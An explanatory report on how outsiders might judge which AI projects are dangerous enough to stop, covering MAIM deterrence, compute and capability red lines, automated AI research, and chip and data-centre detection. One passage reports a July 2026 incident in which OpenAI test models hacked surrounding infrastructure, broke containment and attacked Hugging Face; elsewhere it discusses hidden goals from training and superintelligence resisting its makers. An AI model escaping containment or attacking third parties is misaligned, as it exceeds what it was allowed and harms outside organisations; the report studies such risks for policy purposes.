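# Identifying which emerging AI projects are dangerous enough to warrant preemption

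## What does it take to call an AI project dangerous enough to stop?

Several proposals for surviving advanced AI rely on somebody stopping a dangerous AI project before it finishes. A government, an alliance, a company or another AI system might do this, by means ranging from sanctions to sabotage and air strikes. These proposals all assume that outsiders can identify the dangerous project early and with few mistakes. Nuclear inspectors have a comparable task, but they look for a known kind of device that needs a known kind of material. A dangerous AI project may use the same chips, buildings and staff as a harmless one.

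An AI project is any organised effort to build or run an advanced AI system, whether by a company, a state, a small group, or an AI system acting without anyone's permission. Most of the worry concerns projects that aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and is far more capable than any human.

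### Training, compute and alignment

Developers train such systems by running data through a very large network of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) and changing the numbers little by little so that the output improves. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward when the result meets its trainers' criteria. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the system without repeating the expensive training. Some developers publish this file, and their models are called open-weight models.

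Most schemes for monitoring AI projects start with compute, the computing power needed to train and run a system, because it correlates with a model's performance and because chips are physical objects that people can track and count. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and adds that this relationship has held while compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude.

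*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a system as aligned with its users or designers, roughly, if and only if it acts as they intend. Writers who worry about catastrophe usually also require the system's aims to match what its developers, or humanity, intend, even in situations it has not yet met. Training cannot guarantee this. Rendall and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, while its reasons remain largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to be honest and one that gives honest answers because they earn reward will produce similar transcripts for as long as their answers are graded. A very capable misaligned system could do great harm without malice, by using up resources that people need while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them.

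### Misaligned, reckless and hostile projects

"Dangerous" covers at least three conditions, and they leave different evidence.

In a misaligned project, the AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and may not know about. An incident in July 2026 shows, on a small scale, what evidence this can leave. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose AI was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the matter primarily as a security issue, and only later concluded that its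 models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had kept internal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denies that the agent went "rogue", because it did what its testers asked, though it cheated to do so. On either description, the evidence came from the models' behaviour, through the intrusion at Hugging Face and OpenAI's own records, and could not have been found in OpenAI's published plans.

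A project is reckless if its developers accept a high risk of catastrophe or fail to check for one, whatever their intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk was acceptable. Compton put the limit at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations suggested that the true risk was lower. The evidence of recklessness is in people's decisions, including who asked for a risk estimate, what risk they accepted, and which tests they ran or dropped to meet a deadline. These decisions are weak evidence about the AI system itself, because a reckless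 developer may still produce a well-behaved system and a careful one may fail.

The controllers of a hostile project intend to use its AI system to dominate or harm others. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this threat from both states and small groups. A state might pursue a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so complete that it could decide its rivals' fate. As an example of a small group, they cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured over 5,000, and they ask what a similar group could do with AI assistance. The AI in a hostile project may be perfectly aligned, in the sense that it does exactly what its controllers ask, so an observer needs evidence of their purpose, such as what the leaders want, what they have told their followers and what else they are buying.

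This last possibility means that a general verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can mislead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover by misaligned AGI and catastrophic misuse of aligned AGI as separate risks, and they note that the two may be anti-correlated, since learning that a takeover is unrealistic may make misuse more probable. Evidence that a system is obedient is therefore a reason for concern if the people giving the orders are hostile. The categories can also overlap in one project. A government that gambles on superintelligence to subdue its neighbours is both hostile and reckless, and if the gamble fails, its project is misaligned as well.

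### Where the question comes from

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described an influential version of this problem in his 2022 blog post *Racing through a minefield*. The "AI deployment problem", as he called it, is what a developer should do when it may be about to build extremely powerful and perhaps dangerous AI. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let somebody less cautious cause one. Karnofsky divided the actors into cautious and incautious ones, and hoped that the cautious ones together would always have the power to contain the rest. One measure he considered was for governments to monitor AI projects worldwide and stop the dangerous ones. He acknowledged that it may be hard to tell whether an AI system is dangerously misaligned, and that in a dire situation governments might have to take drastic steps on limited information.

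A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, describes a "rival AI deployment problem", in which an actor has highly convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The actor can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion. The post favours an agreement as the least bad option. This scenario depends on states knowing how far their rivals have got, and the post concedes that they often have not known. The United States was surprised by how quickly the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, and had overestimated how close Nazi Germany was to building one.

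The best-known strategy that depends on such knowledge is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and, in the extreme case, by physically attacking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that neither side will make such a bid because each can foresee the sabotage. They regard MAIM as both a description of the existing situation between the AI superpowers and a proposal for maintaining it. Among other objections, critics doubt that states could agree on a red line, a threshold that would trigger sabotage. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

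An observer needs to know less to apply MAIM than to solve Karnofsky's problem. Under MAIM, a rival's superintelligence project threatens other states whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. A state that reasons this way does not need to find out whether the AI is aligned. It needs to know only that the project is close to success and that its purpose goes beyond running consumer services. Anyone who wants to stop careless projects and leave careful ones alone still has to consider alignment.

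### Preemption and prevention

Writers on AI often use "preemption" for any forcible step against a project that has not yet done harm, but the word has a narrower meaning in international relations. In *Striking First*, Nichols (2009) defines preemptive war as attacking an enemy who is clearly about to strike, and observes that it has always been an acceptable response to a dire and clear threat. Preventive war means striking a potential enemy while circumstances are favourable, or in early anticipation of a threat that may be only theoretical. The international community has traditionally considered preventive war unwise and immoral.

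Most proposals for dealing with AI projects are preventive by this standard. Burdette and Demelash accordingly ask, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whether AGI development could tempt states into preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words. Their abstract refers to "preventive sabotage", while elsewhere they describe a government superintelligence compound as vulnerable to "preemptive attack".

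Preemption and prevention require different kinds of proof. An observer who wants to preempt can point to something already happening, such as troops massing at a border, while one who wants to prevent has to defend a forecast. For AI, that forecast covers what a training run will produce, how the resulting system will behave, and what its owners will do with it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to keep a nuclear-armed rival from an "ostensibly harmless activity", and they expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. But they do not rule out such a war, and they think it would become more likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, improving their successors in a rapid and self-reinforcing cycle. That case might be closer to preemption proper,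 although the observer would still be inferring an attack, or a disaster, from a research programme.

### The observer

Observers, meaning those who must make this judgement from outside, differ in what they can see. A state has satellites, spies and legal powers over companies on its own territory. A coalition can pool such information if its members are willing to share it. A rival developer understands the technology best and may learn a good deal through the labour market, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. Karnofsky warned that a developer can easily believe that its own systems are safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore press on, a bias that could affect any of these observers.

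The observer might also be an AI system working for one of these parties. Karnofsky imagined governments using AI to look for signs of dangerous projects worldwide, and even to interfere with them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether a facility keeps to its declared limits, so that no human inspector learns trade or military secrets. An AI observer could read far more material than any team of analysts. But a misaligned observer would itself be a dangerous project, and the party using it would have to judge its alignment with the same imperfect methods that make other people's systems hard to judge.

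### A chain of four claims

To call a project dangerous enough to stop, an observer has to assert four things:

1. The project exists, and the observer knows who runs it and where.
2. It is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or soon will be.
3. Its AI system or its controllers are unsafe, in one of the senses above.
4. There is still time to act.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Information about chips and buildings bears on the first claim and, to some extent, the second. But Rendall and colleagues caution that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. The third claim is about what goes on inside a model or in its owners' minds. The fourth depends on the speed of progress, which may change. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research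 and build their own successors, would need only a tenfold speed-up to fit a decade of development into a year.

Because all four claims must hold together, confidence leaks away at every step. In the language of probability, the observer's confidence in the whole is the product

P(exists) × P(capable, given that it exists) × P(unsafe, given both) × P(time remains, given all three).

An observer who is 90% sure at each of the four steps is only about 66% sure of the conclusion. If the first, second and fourth figures are 95%, 90% and 80% but the third is 50%, the product drops to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why excellent satellite pictures cannot make up for ignorance about alignment or intent.

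The claims are also hard to establish together, because an observer who waits will usually learn more about what a project can do and how its AI behaves, but will have less time to act on that knowledge. Rendall and colleagues argue that the only chance to stop a superintelligent system bent on resisting its makers would come before it reached superintelligence, and therefore before anyone could have observed it at full capability.

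A mistake about any one of the four claims is enough to make the judgement wrong. The observer may raise a false alarm by condemning a harmless project, because it was less capable than it looked or its developers were careful, or may miss a threat by failing to recognise a dangerous one. These errors have very different consequences, and an observer who lowers the standard of proof to avoid missed threats will raise more false alarms. An observer who is right about the danger can still misjudge the timing, and act too late or strike years before it was necessary, when an agreement was still possible.

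## Where have people proposed to draw the line?

Arguing all four claims from scratch for every project would usually take too long, so most proposals set a red line in advance and use one observable fact as a proxy for all four. That fact may be how much compute goes into a project, what its AI system can do, what work the system is doing, or how the people in charge deal with outsiders.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) contains a useful checklist for comparing these lines. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants states to forestall advanced AI development altogether, and its essay sets out where MAIM falls short as deterrence. On its account, a threat deters a rival only if seven conditions hold:

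1. The rival cannot take the feared action without crossing the red line.
2. The side making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is credibly able to carry out the threat.
5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Only the first three conditions apply to the line itself, and the last four concern force and resolve. The first three require every dangerous project to cross the line, but they allow any number of harmless projects to cross it too. A ban on all computers, for example, would satisfy the first condition. Such a line can still work for deterrence, because developers of harmless projects who know the rule can keep to it. But an observer who wants to know whether a particular project is dangerous needs a line that harmless projects rarely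 cross.

### Compute

The most detailed compute limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty also written at MIRI. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and the developer would have to disclose its code and data first. The upper limit is below the compute used to train well-known models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident.

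*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

| Proposal | Prohibited training run (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored run (FLOP) | Limits on processing speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | above 10^24 | above 10^22 | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
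| Al Ramiah and colleagues | above 10^25 | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | above 10^27 | above 10^25 | licence above 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | above 10^27 | above 10^25 | licence above 10^18, ban above 10^20 |

A limit on computing speed gives more warning time by making large runs take longer. An H100 performs just under 10^15 operations per second, so a ceiling of 10^19 allows about 10,000 of them, which would take about three years at full use to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's ceiling, which is ten times higher, the same run would take less than four months.

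Compute lines do best on the third condition because a number is easy to communicate. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over wording. Outsiders' ability to monitor compute depends largely on how small a facility they can find.

The first condition is harder to meet, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that it drops threefold each year, and that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. At that rate, little more than six years of progress would close the thousandfold gap between the strictest and laxest prohibitions in the table. A project that waits long enough can therefore build a dangerous system without crossing a fixed line. The draft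 treaty restricts research into better training methods to prevent this. It also allows the head of its technical body to change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, when delay would be a security risk.

A training limit also misses anyone who starts from someone else's finished model. The draft treaty prohibits further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, but a group that only runs a stolen or published model does no training.

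False alarms would be common with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than that to train, and none had caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues accept these false alarms because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could be fatal.

### Capabilities

Scher and colleagues propose limiting compute. They would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it.

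Hendrycks and colleagues propose three "critical capabilities" to guide policy: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They reject AGI as a threshold because AI progresses unevenly, so there would be no clear moment at which AGI had arrived. For example, a system might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes.

AI companies have similar lists in their safety frameworks, which are documents committing them to tests and safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. A system rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Companies use these thresholds to decide when to protect their own systems better. The thresholds don't authorize anyone else to stop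 a project, and outsiders mostly learn from the company that one has been crossed.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. It left the choice of limits to them. Its examples included AI systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down after losing control of them.

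Capability lines track the danger most directly, so they meet the first condition well if the list of capabilities is complete. They are much harder to monitor, and MIRI gives several reasons. Capabilities tend to advance together, so a company trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be, even at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities. And a model can improve considerably after its main training, through further tuning or software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. A foreign government faces the same uncertainties from outside the company. Even OpenAI was still testing how well its models could exploit software when the models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

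Capability lines can also come too late. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, which requires far more intrusive measures.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. A loss limit has an advantage over a FLOP limit, because more efficient training methods lower the loss and so bring a project nearer to the line. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing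 a limit on it. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, among other things, so two models with the same loss could differ widely in what they can do. Companies also rarely publish the figure, so a rival state would have to obtain it by agreement or espionage.

### Automated research

The line most closely associated with MAIM is drawn at an activity called intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term only for fully autonomous research, not the AI-assisted research done today. They imagine making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and having the copies design the next generation together. Hendrycks later gave a fleet of thousands of such AIs as an example of a red line. He predicted that a recursion would take months and that outsiders could detect and disrupt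 it.

Unlike a compute limit, this line spares consumer services and most ordinary research. It would miss a terrorist group that uses an existing model to design a pathogen. It would also miss any project that reaches superintelligence without recursion, though Hendrycks and colleagues think recursion is the most likely route.

MIRI objects that waiting until someone deploys systems capable of recursion means reacting at the last possible moment. Very little separates an acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, from using the same systems to build a decisive weapon. An observer who waited that long would need extremely good monitoring and would have to respond almost immediately.

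Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. But how fast a recursion would run is an open question. In arguing that recursion is the most likely path to dominance, they also write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting AI research at machine speed, which could leave rivals little time.

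They add that if recursion proves too late a line, the inspections and other transparency measures they recommend could help states enforce earlier ones. MIRI considers this circular, because states are supposed to obtain transparency by threatening sabotage, but without transparency they cannot tell whether a rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage. In MIRI's view, a state could avoid this problem only by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and other states would have reason to resist such blackmail. MIRI therefore calls for lines drawn much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, published seven months after MIRI's essay, takes this approach.

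The other objection concerns gradual progress. In "salami slicing", an aggressor advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. MIRI expects automated research to arrive this way, as each new model speeds up its developers' work a little more.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Some caution is warranted because Claude worked under human supervision and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

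Under the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a laboratory at 26% is still doing AI-assisted research, and there is no reason to stop it at 40% or 70% either. A developer could even automate nearly everything, keep one employee to approve each step, and claim that its research was not fully autonomous. A project can therefore cross into recursion gradually, with no single day on which a rival could say it had happened.

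The consequences, however, may not grow as evenly as the share. Suppose that AI does a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, a share of 26% would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. A share of 50% would double the speed, 90% would give the tenfold speed-up that fits a decade of research into a year, and 99% would make research a hundred times as fast. On these assumptions, a line at full automation would come after most of the acceleration has begun, while a line at 50% would class laboratories as dangerous enough to preempt when they are moving only twice as fast as before.

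The formula leaves out the help AI gives people with work they still lead. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the gain to AI. The two estimates measure different things, but together they suggest that the share of AI-led work is a poor guide to the speed of progress.

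An outsider would struggle to apply even a precise percentage. At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A hostile government would not be invited to conduct such a review. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

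### Do red lines need to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. They note that American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" means too little to serve as a threshold, but they expect continuing talks between states to clarify a vague line. If talks fail, a rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

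The argument weakens MIRI's third condition. A government that is unsure how far it can go may well stop short, and a vague line is less useful to a rival that wants to advance in small steps right up to the limit.

But the comparisons help less with monitoring. If a cyberattack blacked out a country, everyone would notice and the uncertainty would be about the response, whereas someone watching an AI project may not know that anything has happened. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court can hear evidence and give a ruling that both sides must accept, but no court has that power over the United States and China. The power grid's survival also doesn't prove that ambiguity protected it, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it.

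Early escalation is also an unreliable way to send a warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example escalation ladder on which covert sabotage is the first step beyond espionage, and observes that many cyberattacks can be disguised because training runs are unpredictable. A developer who blames a failed run on faulty chips has received no warning. Sabotage obvious enough to be recognized as a warning carries a greater risk of retaliation, and if the observer has misjudged the project, the warning is a false alarm.

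A state may benefit from keeping rivals unsure of its threshold for preemption, but its own officials still need to know what evidence would make them act.

### Hardening and secrecy

States could judge a project by its conduct, without seeing its AI. Writers on MAIM emphasise two kinds of conduct, hardening a project (protecting it against attack) and refusing transparency. Hendrycks and colleagues compare hardening to missile defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences so that both would stay vulnerable and neither would be tempted to strike first. Mere rumours that a rival was fortifying its data centres could cause alarm, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that if a rival hardens its project and still ignores demands for transparency and negotiation after several rounds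 of escalation, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

Under the draft treaty's definitions, the parties would presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits was aimed at creating superintelligence. An observer would then not have to prove intent, but only where states have already agreed on the limits.

These lines are fairly easy to communicate and, in part, to monitor. A state knows when its request for an inspection has been refused. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so observers might have years to notice the construction. However, these lines don't meet the first condition, because a project can be reckless or misaligned even if it operates in an unprotected building and allows inspections.

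Innocent developers also have reasons to harden their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues urge better security at AI companies to keep terrorists from stealing model weights, and some of the same measures would keep out a foreign intelligence service. In the sequence Hendrycks and Khoja describe, the rival hardens its project after others have begun to interfere with it. Any government might protect a laboratory under attack, whatever it meant to do with the AI, so the observer would be treating a reaction to its own sabotage as proof of hostile intent. Refusing inspection is also ambiguous evidence, because states and companies have secrets unrelated to superintelligence.

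### Alignment as a criterion

Almost all of these lines would stay where they are even if the AI system were perfectly aligned. The draft treaty comes closest to an exception in its provision for monitored training runs, which the technical body could pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase the treaty does not define. Pachocki's common limits depend on whether companies have reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Reaching that milestone would show that a company can check its systems, but the company might then find that its model is misaligned.

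The proposals leave alignment out of their criteria partly because their authors think the criteria work without it. Under MAIM, even an obedient superintelligence counts as a threat if a rival owns it. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on course to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, so they treat every sufficiently large project as unsafe and see no need to assess each one's alignment.

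Alignment would also make a poor red line by MIRI's criteria. It has no agreed unit of measurement that one state could use in a warning to another. Monitoring it would be even harder. Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of AI systems as effectively opaque, and argue that nobody can say with certainty how a system would act in situations unlike its training. The difficulty would grow during a recursion, because each generation of AI would design the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call control of that process a "wicked problem", meaning that its requirements are hard to define fully and nobody can fully test solutions in advance.

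A line that doesn't depend on alignment can still prevent a catastrophe, but it applies equally to careful and careless developers. Under the draft treaty, a company would need a special exemption to train above 10^24 FLOP even if it had made its systems safe.

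## How much computing power can a project hide?

A limit on compute restrains only the projects whose chips somebody can find. Under an agreement, states might declare their chips and let inspectors count them. Without one, an observer has to rely on what arms controllers call national technical means, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes as methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. These methods work because somebody has to make and buy the chips, and running them uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat.

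### Following the chips

Very few factories can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the world's supply therefore appears in the accounts of a handful of companies.

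Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, takes advantage of this in its public database, *AI Chip Owners*. It estimates total sales from the chip vendors' revenue and earnings commentary, then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on the results in July 2026, reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. (The unit appears to be the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI uses for its totals.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in Chinese hands and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

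However, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and sales records have other gaps. Epoch AI counts a chip when the vendor delivers it to its immediate customer, who may be a server assembler, and the chip may not be in use until months later. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, the database lists them under the cloud company. It leaves out smuggled chips.

The gaps may be large for China, the case that matters most to American observers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, based on known shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and rented Western cloud capacity. That is more than twice the Chinese total that Koopmanschap and Barten give. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a rented chip may never enter China, but the difference suggests how much an observer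 can miss by relying on vendors' records. A second ChinaTalk author estimated how many chips China's AI industry would need for the work it does and arrived at 2.8 million. This method involves a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is only weak confirmation.

Customs and financial data could fill some of the gaps, because smuggled chips have to cross a border and somebody has to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts (MW), would cost around $380 million. A shell company spending that much might attract a financial investigator's attention, but a cluster of 100 chips would cost less than $4 million, which many ordinary firms spend on equipment. Neither kind of record helps much against a government that makes its own chips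 and pays for them from its own budget. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include financial intelligence, and only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading.

### Heat, power and permits

Chips give off so much heat that a large AI data centre usually needs cooling equipment outside the building. Analysts look for this equipment in satellite images, where it appears as rows of boxes topped with fans, either on the roof or around the walls. They also look for backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

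The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of the site's size. Epoch AI estimates how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its dimensions and its fans, and then calculates

computing power draw = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Analysts divide the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, to get the number of chips. They can rarely see what kind of chip is inside, so they usually infer it from which chips the site's owner was buying shortly before the building opened.

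At a Google data centre in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

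Published permits help observers estimate a data centre's power demand, though secretive states may not publish any. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application often lists the number of generators and the power of each. Builders often size the backup supply to match the site's peak demand, although Epoch AI finds this less true of the largest AI sites.

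Electricity use is another clue. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 MW, but it would have to distinguish a data centre from smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The utility also has to share its records, so this is a poor method for watching a hostile country. A project that generates its own power would not appear in those records.

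Koopmanschap and Barten also briefly consider two other methods. An intelligence service could monitor a site's network traffic, but the distinctive exchanges between chips during training stay on the internal network. It could also place sensors nearby to pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions or vibrations from the cooling machinery. This might work even for an underground facility, but the service would first have to find a place to put the sensors.

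Images are particularly useful for checking companies' claims. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst compared press releases about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with pictures of the site. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but pictures from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Elon Musk's company xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35. The capacity of Musk's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, was exaggerated. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling there.

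In all these cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists report describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look like generic industrial buildings. Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases before they turn to the images. They recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, only after reading in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in the state.

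Koopmanschap and Barten also write that the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue housed about 15% of the world's frontier chips, but the other 85% were not necessarily hidden. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* shows that the estimate dates from November 2025, when the catalogue was new and contained little more than a dozen sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, because its researchers had examined more places, many of them well publicised. The chips still missing from the catalogue include an unknown number that nobody is trying to hide.

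### Where detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, making sure new chips are monitored, and finding existing undeclared chips. In their analysis, the first two remain feasible as the forbidden cluster gets smaller, because inspectors can watch chips one by one and few factories make them. Finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first. If nobody deliberately hides them, detection mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and quickly gets worse below that.

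The main reason is cooling. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 MW of heat and usually needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of them beside such a small building is conspicuous.

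Air-cooled chillers are enough to cool a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents. These long boxes, which sit on a roof or a concrete pad, are also common at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its outdoor condensers look like those of ordinary air conditioning. About 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged air-conditioning units of this kind.

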